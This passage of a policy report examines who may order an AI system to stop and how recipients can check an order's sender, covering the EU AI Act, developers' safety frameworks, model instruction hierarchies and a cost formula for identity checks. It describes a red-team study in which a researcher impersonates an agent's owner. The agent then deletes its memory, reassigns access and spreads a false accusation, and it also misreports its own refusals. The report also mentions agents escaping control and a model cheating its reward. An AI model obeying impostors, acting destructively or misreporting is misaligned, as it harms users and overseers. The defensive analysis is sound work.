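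The government also has to know whom to contact. Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to ask who owns the mechanism that could stop an incident and how to contact them. The owner may not be the developer. A developer can block the account of a criminal who is misusing its commercial model. But if an agent has escaped onto other computers without its operator's knowledge, stopping it may take coordinated action at several levels, for instance by the companies that run the data centres and networks it uses.

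Each of these companies would have to decide whether its order was genuine, some with little evidence beyond the order itself. A data-centre operator told to disconnect a customer's servers probably cannot see what the model on them is doing. Calling the developer might help, but the developer may have lost control of the model or may object to the order. A forger would target the least prepared company, so the contact list has to include data centres and networks as well as developers, and every company on it needs a way to call the government back.

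Companies that only use AI would face a related fraud. The House bill would require a developer to notify its users about a shutdown order, and criminals could imitate those notices. At 03:10, the purchasing firm's night operator might receive a message saying that the government has shut down the agents' model, with a link for moving all 200 agents to a backup service. The operator can check whether the agents have stopped and contact the supplier through a saved address instead of the link. Even if the shutdown is real, connecting the agents to a new service could give a stranger control over the firm's spending, so the operator should leave them paused until someone with the authority to do so approves the move.

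## What laws and AI companies' published rules say about who may override

Supporters of the four views want partly different things, but they also disagree about three questions of fact. The first is whether laws and companies' published rules already settle who may override an AI system, in which case a firm can look up the answer. The second is whether an AI model can reliably judge who is giving it an order, in which case a firm could leave the checking to the model. The third is whether identity checks do more harm than good when people are under pressure. Those who would let anyone stop a system, or let staff act first and answer for it later, tend to think the checks do more harm.

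Several existing rules require that someone be able to stop an AI system, but only some name the person or body. The rules seldom require that person to prove who they are.

### A survey of forty laws, standards and policies

In 2026, Perez examined forty instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI systems or services, including statutes, an executive order, a treaty, technical standards and company policies. Perez left out laws on older activities in which people now use AI, such as driving, and laws that ban a particular output, such as deepfakes. The list does not cover every country, and Britain, Canada and India, among others, had no binding AI statute in July 2026.

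Perez asks four questions about any stop. For version A, the order to stop all 200 purchasing agents, Perez would ask whether the firm has the technical means to halt the agents, who has the authority to order it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. The last question comes closest to identity, but it is about whether the firm should take a warehouse clerk's warning as seriously as an engineer's, not whether the person claiming to be the clerk really is. A law could therefore cover all four questions well and still fail to protect a company from an impostor.

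Only seven of the forty contain a binding requirement on stopping. The proportion is low partly because thirteen of the forty are similar laws on companion chatbots, from twelve US states, none of which requires a stop. Counting those thirteen as one would make it seven out of 28.

| Law | Who may order a stop or must carry it out | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | People assigned to oversee the system, the company using it and its supplier; authorities can order a withdrawal or recall | Mainly when the system presents a risk or breaks the rules |
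| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown | To prevent imminent harm to life or body |
| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | The Minister of Science and ICT | After an investigation finds a violation |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developers and suppliers must act; state agencies may require a suspension | After a serious incident |
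| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Suppliers must stop illegal content; regulators may suspend the service | When a supplier refuses to make corrections, or the case is serious |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Suppliers must limit or stop the service; regulators may order it stopped | For suppliers, a major security threat; for regulators, a refusal to make corrections or a serious case |
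| California, AI Transparency Act | The supplier must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours | When the customer has disabled the labelling of AI content |

Only the EU act, Korea's older act and Vietnam's law provide for stopping the AI system itself. The others mostly provide for suspending a service or ending a customer's right to use it. Perez also found that no law in force covers the servers an agent runs on, their processors or their power supply. A data-centre operator ordered to disconnect a customer's AI model therefore has no AI law to consult about whom to obey.

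Perez reprints the relevant provisions of all seven laws, and none of them explains how the recipient of an order should check who sent it. The gap is widest in Korea's older act. A genuine shutdown request could come from the head of any central agency, a term the act does not define, so a company cannot easily prepare a list of people to call back. The act excuses a company that has "good cause" for not complying, and a company could argue that ten minutes spent confirming a doubtful request qualifies, though the act does not settle the point. The AI Kill Switch Act proposed in Congress contains no such excuse.

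None of the seven fully explains how several companies should coordinate a stop, what records they must keep or when the system may run again. Without a rule on restarting, a company has no official procedure to compare a forged all-clear with.

Perez would require companies to authenticate every stop command and verify that its sender may order that particular measure, because dividing the power to stop among more people gives impostors more people to imitate. Both the check and the stop should run outside the agent. For physical equipment, Perez would also require a manual control that anyone present can use without credentials. This applies the open stop where a person has to be standing beside the hazard to use the control, and the strict view elsewhere.

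Perez also studied 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them. In 632 of the incidents without a stop, a stop was conceivable. The legal authority to stop the system, or to make someone else stop it, was missing in 506 of these cases, and the technology was missing in the other 126.

These figures may be unreliable because two AI models did the initial coding and agreed on whether a stop was feasible only 60 per cent of the time. The coding rules also treated deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap by definition. The pattern is reversed for agents, where the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. A rule naming who may stop an agent would have achieved little in those 30 cases, most of which involved vehicles and robots.

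### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules on who may stop a system. In the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, Article 14(4)(e) requires suppliers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The requirement applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so suppliers have some room to argue about what they need to build.

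The company using the system chooses the people who oversee it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but the company can organise the oversight as it likes.

Suppose a company uses AI to screen job applications, which counts as a high-risk use, and has assigned its night operator to oversee the system. The operator has the authority to stop it without an order from anyone. If a message arrives in the director's name, the operator can treat it as information and check whether the system is misbehaving. When the override is a stop, who raised the alarm therefore matters much less under the Act, as long as someone with authority is on duty.

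But the Act does not require the button to check that the person pressing it is one of the people assigned, or forbid anyone else to press it. A company could justify putting the button on a wall or behind a login with a hardware key. The right choice depends on how safe the system is once stopped, and the Act does not define a safe state.

Article 14(4)(d) also lets overseers override or reverse the system's output. An override can tighten control, but it can also loosen it, for example when someone reinstates an applicant whom the system rejected for a forged qualification. An impostor with an overseer's login could do the same. The article does not require stronger proof of identity for overrides that loosen control, and it does not cover restarting a system after a stop.

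### Two people for a match, one company for a suspension

Article 14(5) is much more specific and requires two people to confirm a biometric match. Each must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must verify the match separately. As with the military's two-person rule, a colleague's automatic approval is not enough. However, in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the settings where a wrong match can do the most harm, the EU rule does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

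The two people check the identity of the person in front of the camera, and the article does not specify how they prove their own. The article also governs acting on the system's output, which is closer to releasing a system than to stopping it. Still, it suggests that EU legislators are willing to require joint approval and a record of names when a mistake could seriously harm someone. They required neither for the stop button, which fits the view that stopping a system should need less proof than letting it act.

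Article 26(5) requires the company as a whole to suspend use if it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk. It must also inform the supplier or distributor and the national authority without undue delay. The duty depends on evidence of danger, which could come from anyone. An anonymous message with a convincing screenshot might give the company reason to suspend, while a message from the real director saying only "emergency" might not.

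The article does not specify which employee decides on a suspension, how that person confirms an instruction from a manager, or who may end the suspension. Perez adds that the company can do little to find risks itself, because the supplier writes the instructions and users cannot inspect the model.

National authorities can require a supplier to withdraw or recall a dangerous system, and the European Commission can require the same for a general-purpose model. No public authority can stop a system directly. Each company passes information to the next, and nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped.

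A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, legally becomes the supplier and takes on the supplier's duties, even if another company still runs the model. In an emergency, the new supplier may have to ask the model's developer to cut off access, and the developer then has to check whether the caller represents that supplier. The Act requires the developer to give the new supplier information and technical access, but Perez notes that these duties mainly concern proving that the system meets the rules.

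None of these three provisions applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to the dates the Commission had proposed, which are 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in service on those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore run an older recruitment system for years without a stop button.

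Industrial machines are now regulated separately, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Engineers will then have to fit an AI stop alongside the older emergency stop, which anyone within reach can press. If the new rules allowed only assigned overseers to use the AI stop, the same machine could have two stops with different rules about who may use them.

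### What AI developers publish about halting

The largest AI developers publish frameworks describing how they will handle dangerous models. Perez compared the current versions and concluded that none provides for halting a model that is already running.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, took effect in July 2026. It sets out three scenarios for what competitors might be doing and, in two of them, commits the company to delay development and deployment as needed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, commits the company to halt further development of a model that reaches its "Critical" level of danger until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, provides for withholding a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but the company makes that judgement before release.

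The companies' frameworks describe which executives and committees take part in decisions. OpenAI's leadership makes final decisions, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group. Under Anthropic's October 2024 version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made deployment decisions. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 version, internal councils reviewed the company's plans for dangerous models.

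These procedures suit decisions that take days, but they do not help an engineer who receives a message at three in the morning, apparently from the chief executive, ordering a halt to a training run that has cost millions of dollars. Perez's account of the halting commitments does not mention checking the identity of the person who orders a halt or requiring joint approval.

Google DeepMind's framework comes close to addressing overrides that loosen safeguards. When the company assesses a model's remaining risk, it considers how likely someone is to circumvent, deactivate or subvert the model's safeguards. An impostor could do this by persuading staff to switch off a filter, so checks on who may order such a change should reduce that risk.

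Perez's conclusion about running models is a fair reading of the three current frameworks, but it understates the companies' commitments. Anthropic's 2024 policy promised internal procedures and exercises for several kinds of emergency, including restricting access to a deployed model as a last resort. That is a way to halt a running model, although the policy did not specify who would give the order.

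Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable, but each company judges for itself whether they are. Perez covers the code under EU law rather than company policy, which partly explains the gap in the comparison. As Perez describes it, the withdrawal clause includes no procedure for confirming that an order to withdraw is genuine.

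Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard*, from 2022, requires the company's developers to describe how they would return a system to an earlier version or turn features off, including how long each change takes to reach every place where the system runs. They must also make sure that overseers can understand when and how to interrupt the system. This information would be useful to an emergency planner, but the standard assumes that the system can be stopped and does not require anyone to build that ability.

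### Joint approval for model weights

Some developers describe joint approval for access to model weights rather than for overrides. Anthropic listed two-party authorization for this access among its controls when it introduced stricter security in May 2025. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere, without the developer's safeguards.

Two-party access to the weights does not show that Anthropic requires two people for an override. An engineer can block users or shut down servers without copying any weights, so a company might protect the weights with two approvals and still let one person stop the service. This would be sensible, because theft of the weights is permanent while a short interruption usually is not. But one person might also be able to turn off a safety filter, a serious weakness that the control on the weights would not prevent.

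The two kinds of control can still interfere with each other. Suppose a company wants to replace a misbehaving model with last month's version. If loading the older weights requires two approvals, an engineer working alone at night can switch off the current model but cannot restore the service. The company would need a second approver on call, and should make sure the two-approval rule does not also delay the shutdown.

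### Stop features in agents already on sale

Businesses usually buy agents as finished products, so they rely on the product's documentation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents from public information and correspondence with their developers. It found that most developers disclosed little about safety. Several agents, including products from Alibaba, HubSpot and IBM, acted autonomously but had no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment.

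If the only stop control halted every agent, the purchasing firm's night operator could not pause the 180 buying agents without also stopping the 20 that screen payments for fraud. The firm would have to build its own way to stop only the buying agents, for instance by cutting off their access to the payment program. Documentation of this limit would let the firm plan for it rather than risk discovering it during an emergency.

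Tracing an order to a person is also hard with current products. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorization. They found few documented deployments that reliably kept every important action traceable to a human, within what that human had delegated and open to challenge afterwards. As with the Index, the finding covers what developers and researchers have documented, and some companies may do better in private.

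### Unpublished procedures

Developers sometimes halt work without a published rule for doing so. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had reversed part of a model's training in February, after finding that the model had learned to cheat its reward system, and had frozen some of its training environments in April. It announced neither step at the time. OpenAI paused some internal uses of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, but it kept developing the model in isolated environments. Someone at each company had the authority to order these steps, and staff carried them out.

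These were planned decisions by people who could talk to one another, so they reveal little about how either company would treat an urgent order from someone whose identity was uncertain. The companies may also have procedures for this that don't appear in their public frameworks, since they have good reason to keep parts of them secret. If a company published the names of the people who can halt a model, thieves would know whose keys to steal and impostors would know whom to imitate. An attacker who knew the call-back number could jam it.

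Secrecy is much harder to justify for the general design. Security engineers have long held that a lock should stay secure even if a burglar knows how it works, as long as the burglar lacks the key. By that standard, a developer could safely publish these points:

- whether one person can order a stop;
- how many must approve a restart or the removal of a safeguard;
- whether staff check identity before or after acting;
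- how often they practise, and how long a stop takes.

Outsiders also need some assurance that the written procedure works. Independent evaluators could provide it without revealing names or telephone numbers. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed placing such evaluators inside the leading developers, with the same access as employees and a right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to the arrangement, which is voluntary. The evaluators could test night staff with genuine and forged practice orders, as California's testers might, and publish the results.

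## Whether an AI model can tell who is giving it orders

A firm that finds no answer in the law or in its supplier's policies could leave the identity check to the model. The 200 purchasing agents already read every message in the operations channel, and they respond before anyone could wake a second manager. If they could recognise the real director, the firm would have less need for hardware keys, special consoles and call-backs.

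### Identical messages from two senders

Suppose the real director types "Emergency, stop all agents" at 03:10, and on another night a former contractor types the same words under the same display name. If nothing else reaches the model, its input is identical on both nights. A model computes its response from its input, so it is equally likely to obey either sender. Many models choose their words partly at random, which means the response may vary from night to night, but the odds do not. If m is everything the model receives, then:

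P(model obeys, given m from the director) = P(model obeys, given m from an impostor)

Making the model stricter does not help, because it then refuses the director as often as the impostor. A more capable model has the same problem, because nothing in its input distinguishes the two.

This argument covers only messages that an impostor can reproduce. The firm could give the director a secret phrase and put it in the model's instructions. But staff and agents all read the operations channel, so everyone would learn the phrase the first time the director used it, and somebody might trick a model into revealing it sooner. One-time codes solve the first problem, but they solve the second only if a separate program holds the codes and checks each one the model receives.

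Such a program supplies a fact that the sender cannot simply type. A chat service can do the same by attaching a permanent account number to each message. If the director's messages carry the number 4471 and the contractor's carry 9026, the two inputs differ even when the names and words match. The service has to put the number where senders cannot write, or an impostor can type a line that looks like it. The model also needs information linking 4471 to the director, and the director must still control the account.

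### An agent that checked in one channel and not in another

A real agent failed because it lacked a reliable record of its owner's number. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents their own virtual machines, email accounts, permanent storage and access to the chat service Discord. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it. The agents could run commands and edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them fail.

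One researcher repeatedly asked an agent named Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Changing a display name does not change the account number, so Ash detected the mismatch and refused again.

The researcher, still using the false name, next wrote to Ash in a new private channel, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or to the suspicions it had recorded. Relying on the name and tone of the messages, Ash accepted the researcher as its owner and began to comply with a request to shut down. It also deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of people, changed its own name and reassigned administrative access. Perez describes this agent as having shut itself down for a stranger.

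Ash compared account numbers when the conversation contained both the earlier number and a reason for suspicion, but failed to when it contained neither. A firm that tested its agents only in the operations channel might have concluded that they could detect impostors.

Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent account number into the agent's system instructions, which apply in every channel. They warn that this fix is specific to Discord and gets harder when an agent works across services that lack stable identifiers. Their set-up also suggests that if an agent can edit its own instructions, an impostor could persuade it to replace the owner's number. The firm should therefore keep the number where its agents can read it but not change it, as Fernandez does with the register of authorised signers.

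After the two weeks, a researcher posed as Chris again, told Ash about an invented emergency in which a named person was threatening violence, and asked it to spread the warning as widely as possible. Ash emailed the accusation to its entire mailing list, and within minutes recipients were asking about it. This case resembles the 03:10 message more closely, since it combined a false name with a false emergency, and a review the next morning would have been too late to recall the emails.

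These cases show that the weakness exists, but not how often it occurs. The researchers were looking for failures, and one successful attempt was enough to demonstrate a failure. The agents did better in some other tests. In one, they recognised and rejected an attempt at manipulation. In another, an agent warned a second agent that a researcher was manipulating it.

To estimate a rate, an evaluator would have to send many genuine and forged orders to several models, with and without account numbers, and count both the forgeries obeyed and the genuine orders refused. Testing only forgeries would not be enough, because a model that refused every order would get a perfect score.

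### Writing style as evidence

People often recognise a colleague's messages by their wording, and a model can compare a new message with thousands of old ones. Suppose that one in ten emergency messages in the director's name is forged, and that 90 per cent of the genuine ones match the director's usual style, compared with 30 per cent of the forgeries. Out of 1,000 messages, 810 genuine ones and 30 forgeries would match, so a matching message would have a 3.6 per cent chance of being forged. Of the 160 that did not match, 70 would be forgeries, or 44 per cent.

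Style therefore carries some information, but it may not change what the model should do. If obeying a forged version B costs the firm $500,000 and delaying a genuine one costs $5,000, the agents should obey only when the chance of forgery is below about 1 per cent, and even a perfect match in style doesn't make forgery that unlikely. If obeying a forged version A costs $5,000 and ignoring a genuine one costs $200,000, the agents should stop unless the chance of forgery is above about 98 per cent, so they should stop even when the style matches badly. On these figures, style matters only for orders where the two costs are closer, or for deciding whether to wake somebody.

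The example also assumes an impostor who makes little effort. Anyone who can read the operations channel can copy the director's style, and a language model can do it in seconds. If 85 per cent of forgeries match, a matching message has a 9.5 per cent chance of being forged, barely below the 10 per cent the firm started with.

A real emergency also changes how people write. A director typing on a phone during an evacuation will make mistakes and leave out the usual greeting. If only half of the genuine messages match the director's usual style, and forgeries match 30 per cent of the time as before, a message that doesn't match has a 13 per cent chance of being forged. Style is least useful when the attacker is skilled or the emergency is real.

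An AI model can learn more from context about an order than about who sent it. If an override message claims that the agents are paying a fraudster, an agent can check the payments. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, gives a similar example. A user tells a model to follow the security instructions on a company's internal wiki, but the page includes steps that would disable two-factor login and give outsiders administrative access. The model should ask the user to confirm before doing anything, and it can see the danger without knowing who edited the page.

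### What OpenAI tells its models

The 2025 *Model Spec* ranks instructions by their source. The application that runs the model labels each message with its source, and the model cannot choose the label. The last column of the table applies the ranking to the purchasing firm.

| Level of authority | Source | Example at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the *Model Spec* | A ban on helping to build weapons of mass destruction |
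| System | OpenAI | Extra rules for a particular product |
| Developer | The business that builds the application | The $1,000 daily limit |
| User | The person using the application | A clerk's request to order paper |
| Guideline | Defaults that context can change | The tone of a reply |
| None | Tool results and quoted text | A supplier's email |

Typing the director's name in a message doesn't raise the message's rank. If it arrives as a user message, it cannot lift a limit in the developer's instructions, whoever sent it. An appeal to urgency should not help either. OpenAI tells its models not to let a lower-ranked message change how they read higher-ranked rules, even if the sender claims that thousands of people will die. The real director would have to change the limit through the firm's own software.

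In Version A, whether the agents should stop depends on how the message reaches them. If the firm's software passes it on as a user message, an agent should normally stop unless a higher-ranked instruction forbids it. But if the agents use a tool to fetch messages from the channel, the message counts as a tool result and has no authority unless the firm's instructions give it some. A genuine order to stop could then fail because of how the software delivered it, so the firm should find out whether its chat messages arrive as user messages or tool results.

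OpenAI also describes the user label as partly a catch-all for data that developers want to give the model. If the firm's software labels every message in the chat as a user message, the director, a clerk and an impostor all have the same authority. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one prevails. A forged all-clear at 03:25 could therefore cancel a genuine stop from 03:10, unless the model treated the all-clear as a possible mistake or the firm had reserved restarts for a higher level.

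OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to understand people's intentions in situations that their instructions do not cover. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

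*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an example in the new version that would fit the purchasing firm, in which an agent pays invoices automatically but asks before paying one whose bank details have changed. The change triggers the question, so the agent does not have to recognise an impostor, but it does have to ask the right person. If an agent responds to version B by asking "Are you sure?" in the same chat, the impostor will answer yes. The agent should ask the head of finance, or ask through the override console.

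Another change may weaken this kind of safeguard. The 2025 version directed models to take special care over side effects when the origin of an instruction was unclear, and to lean toward asking before a costly action. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has moved the rule on side effects from root level to user level, so a user can explicitly override it. An impostor whose message counted as the user's might then be able to tell the agent to act without asking. Mowshowitz regrets the change but notes that an AI model consulted about it saw no practical difference, given what users could already do.

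Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases. The 03:10 message is a hard case because it might be genuine, and somebody has to act before anyone knows whether it is. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the document, so a firm cannot treat any of these rules as a guarantee.

### Anthropic's constitution and requests for caution

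The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to the businesses that build on its models, then to users, though this order is not strict. It leaves more to the model's judgement than OpenAI's document does. Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character with OpenAI's emphasis on rules.

The constitution tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. If a user's message contains text supposedly from Anthropic or the business, Claude should generally trust that text no more than it trusts the user, unless something verifies the claim. Claude should also be sceptical of appeals to special authority or urgency.

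Claude can be less wary of unverified instructions to be safer or more careful. Suppose a business allows Claude to swear, but the user's message includes an instruction not to, supposedly from the business. Claude can comply, because it would follow the same instruction from any user. The sender's identity matters only if the request needs more authority than the user already has.

This applies the reasoning behind the open stop button to text. OpenAI's 2025 document reaches a similar position through different rules. It bans high-risk activities without explicit authorization, and requires agents to pass stop requests on to any other agents working for them. Every task must also have a time limit, after which the agent stops until somebody confirms a new one. The October 2026 version adds a section that requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown.

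If the firm lets any employee request a pause, its agents can obey version A without verifying who sent it. Version B is a request for less caution, so the agents should wait for proof of who sent it before they obey.

But a request to do less can also cause harm. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher with a genuine grievance against Ash demanded one concession after another. Ash removed names and other details from its memory files and eventually agreed to leave the server. It told people more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but kept answering them. It refused to show the researcher its full memory file, and it offered to delete the file but later refused. The researcher was not impersonating anyone, and most of the demands would have looked like requests for caution.

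The lower standard of proof should therefore apply only to pauses that are safe enough for anyone to trigger. When a request arrives in the middle of the night, a model may have difficulty distinguishing such a pause from something harmful, so the firm should list in advance what an unverified person can request.

### Whether the model should be the checker

Surapani and colleagues want software to check every use of a tool, and argue that the model should not make the final decision. The software would consult one record of who has delegated authority to whom and another of where the content behind the request came from. In version B, the first record would show that nobody with authority had raised the agent's limit, and the second would show that the idea of exceeding it came from a chat message. The software could block the payment without judging how convincing the message was.

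Ash's failed attempts to stop responding illustrate why this matters, because the agent could announce a limit on its own behaviour but had no mute function to enforce it. Developers are already adding outside checks to some products. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before dots, the company's always-on agents, act.

Defenders of the model's judgement can reply that software checks only what its designers thought of. Ash had permission to send email, so checking only its permissions would not have stopped the false accusation. A model that doubted the story, or asked Chris about it in the channel where Chris normally wrote, could have prevented the harm.

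Sometimes a model has only the conversation from which to judge who is giving an order. An agent may receive the order by email or through a public chat page, or the login service may have failed in the same emergency that prompted the order. OpenAI concedes that a model running inside another company's application cannot know whether the user and the developer are different people. The model still has to respond, and it can do as much harm by ignoring a genuine stop order as by obeying a false one.

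By default, a model in that position should treat the director's name as an unverified claim, pause if pausing is safe, and keep every limit in place. It should then contact a responsible person through an address it already has, and tell the sender what it is waiting for, so that a genuine director knows to use the console. The firm should put this default in its developer-level instructions, so that a chat message has no authority to change it.

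Orders passed between agents need particular care. If one agent believes the 03:10 message and tells the other 199 that the director has lifted the limit, they receive the claim from a colleague they trust. Under Anthropic's constitution, if an agent without the authority to approve something passes on an approval, Claude should treat it only as a report that somebody approved.

Signed grants could provide better evidence. Otsuka and colleagues describe grants that trace an agent's authority back to a person. Each step can narrow the permitted actions but never widen them. They find that OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for granting access, handles a single step well, but that no deployed standard verifies a chain of steps. Until one does, each of the 199 agents should get its limit from the payment program and disregard what the first agent told it.

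The firm can test its arrangements by assuming that a forged message fools all 200 agents. If the payment program still enforces the old limits, and only the console can restart the agents, the impostor can at most pause them. An agent that becomes suspicious can still alert the night operator, who can phone the director.

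## Whether identity checks cost more than they save in an emergency

Phoning the director takes time, and the director may not answer. Every identity check risks delaying or blocking genuine invokers like this, and the firm has to weigh that risk against the harm impostors would do without the check. The balance can differ between an order to stop the system and an order to lift a limit.

### A formula for the comparison

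Suppose that over several years a company receives g genuine emergency calls and m calls from impostors. Its check wrongly refuses a share r of the genuine calls, and each refusal costs D. It catches a share s of the impostors, each of whom would have done harm H. The check pays for itself when:

m × s × H > g × r × D

The left side is the harm the check prevents, and the right side is the harm it causes. In the terms used earlier, r is the false refusal rate and 1 − s is the false acceptance rate.

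A hypothetical company, larger than the purchasing firm, receives 10 genuine calls and 2 from impostors. Its check refuses 10 per cent of genuine callers and catches 95 per cent of impostors, so r is 0.1 and s is 0.95.

| | Order to stop the agents | Order to lift a spending limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of refusing a genuine call (D) | $500,000 | $20,000 |
| Harm from obeying an impostor (H) | $20,000 | $2 million |
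| Harm the check prevents | $38,000 | $3.8 million |
| Harm the check causes | $500,000 | $20,000 |

The company loses $462,000 by verifying who orders a stop and gains $3.78 million by verifying who orders the limit lifted, although the check is equally accurate in both cases.

At these error rates, the check is worthwhile whenever H is more than about 53 per cent of D. H is 4 per cent of D for the stop and 100 times D for the limit, so moderate errors in the estimates would not reverse either result. The check on stops would be justified only if there were at least 27 impostors instead of 2, or if the false refusal rate were below 0.8 per cent. The check on the limit would break even if it caught only one impostor in 200.

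Refusing every order to lift the limit would do slightly better than checking identity. It would prevent all $4 million of harm from the two impostors and cost $200,000 in refused genuine calls, for a gain of $3.8 million. If a cap on each order limited an impostor's gain to $10,000, the check would prevent $19,000 of harm and cause $20,000, so there would be little reason to run it.

The formula counts refusals but not the delay to callers who pass. If the $500,000 builds up evenly over five hours and each check takes ten minutes, the nine genuine callers who pass cost the company another $150,000. On these figures, even a check that never refused anyone would lose money on stops, unless the agents paused while it ran. The formula also omits impostors whom the check deters from calling, so it understates the benefit of checking. It has no term for a genuine, entitled person who gives a wrong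 order.

A company can estimate D and H from its own spending limits, contracts and past outages. Nobody appears to have measured g, m, r or s for overrides of AI systems. Fernandez and others have tested how well software rejects forged signatures, but s also depends on whether an impostor can talk a colleague into bypassing the software. r depends on whether a frightened director remembers a PIN. Evidence on these points comes from outages, frauds and false alarms in other settings.

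### Engineers locked out by their own security

On 4 October 2021 a mistake during maintenance cut Facebook's data centres off from the internet for about six hours. Engineers could not reach the machines remotely because the network was down. The failure also disabled the directory that translates internet names into addresses, which many of the company's repair tools needed. Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, where its own security delayed them further. The company said, in an account quoted by the trade outlet DatacenterDynamics, that the buildings are hard to enter and the equipment is hard to modify even with physical access. Activating the procedures that let staff in took extra time.

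Santosh Janardhan, who ran Facebook's infrastructure and wrote that account, still thought the trade-off worthwhile, because the security protects the company every day and an outage like this should be rare. In the formula's terms, he was weighing a large m from ordinary intruders against a small g. This argument is good for locks on a data centre, which keep out burglars all year, but weaker for a check that applies only to emergency orders, since that check gives no protection on ordinary days.

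Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had two outages in 2025 that lasted longer because its security systems kept staff from the tools they needed, according to the company's *Code Orange* (2025). On 18 November its network failed for about two hours and ten minutes, and on 5 December it failed to serve 28 per cent of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. The November failure is fairly close to an AI override because it began with an automatic update to a machine-learning model that detects bots, and engineers had to undo the effects of that update.

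The login page for Cloudflare's control panel used another Cloudflare product to confirm that visitors were human. When that product failed in November, customers could not log in to change their settings unless they already had an open session or a service token. This is an argument for having the night operator log in at the start of a shift, while the login service still works.

These cases show why r is likely to be higher in an emergency than in normal conditions. Suppose a login service normally refuses 1 per cent of genuine users by mistake, and one emergency in ten takes the service down and locks everyone out. Across emergencies, r is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 11 per cent. A company that measured r only on normal days would underestimate it by a factor of about eleven. Neither Facebook nor Cloudflare has published how many minutes its access controls added, so even these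 well-documented failures do not provide a value for D.

### Impostors who look and sound right

Accepting an impostor has cost companies far more than a few hours' delay. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video conference with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The Hong Kong police said all the other participants were fake. The email that started the fraud had made the employee suspicious, but the video call reassured them. A weak check can therefore be worse than none, because someone who believes they have seen the chief financial officer stops looking for other evidence.

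An impostor can make an attempt with only an imitated voice. In 2025 someone used AI to imitate US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing style and contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) describes the fake call in President Biden's voice that told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in a January 2024 primary. The man who made the recording received $150, and the service he used offered voice cloning for as little as $5 a month. At those prices, a company should expect m to grow.

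Impostors also target the help desk, which can replace a credential they cannot steal. In April 2025 attackers broke into the systems of the British retailer Marks & Spencer. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that they had used "sophisticated impersonation" involving a third party. The company stopped taking online orders for about six weeks and expected to lose roughly £300 million in operating profit. That July the cleaning-products maker Clorox sued Cognizant, which ran its help desk, over a 2023 attack. Clorox alleged that Cognizant's staff had reset passwords and second login factors for a caller without verifying the caller's identity, and claimed about $380 million in damages. Cognizant denied responsibility for the attack.

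An impostor who cannot copy the director's hardware key may report it lost and ask for a new one. If the help desk sends a replacement to anyone who sounds like the director, the security of the override channel depends on how well the help desk can detect an imitation.

### How well people recognise a cloned voice

Several experiments give rough values for r and s when people judge by ear. Barrington and colleagues cloned 220 people's voices from two short recordings each. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, who did not know that some voices were artificial, and asked whether both clips came from the same person. When one clip was real and the other a clone of the same speaker, the median listener said they were the same person 83 per cent of the time. Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and tried to tell which were artificial. They correctly identified 61 per cent of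 the clones and 67 per cent of the real voices.

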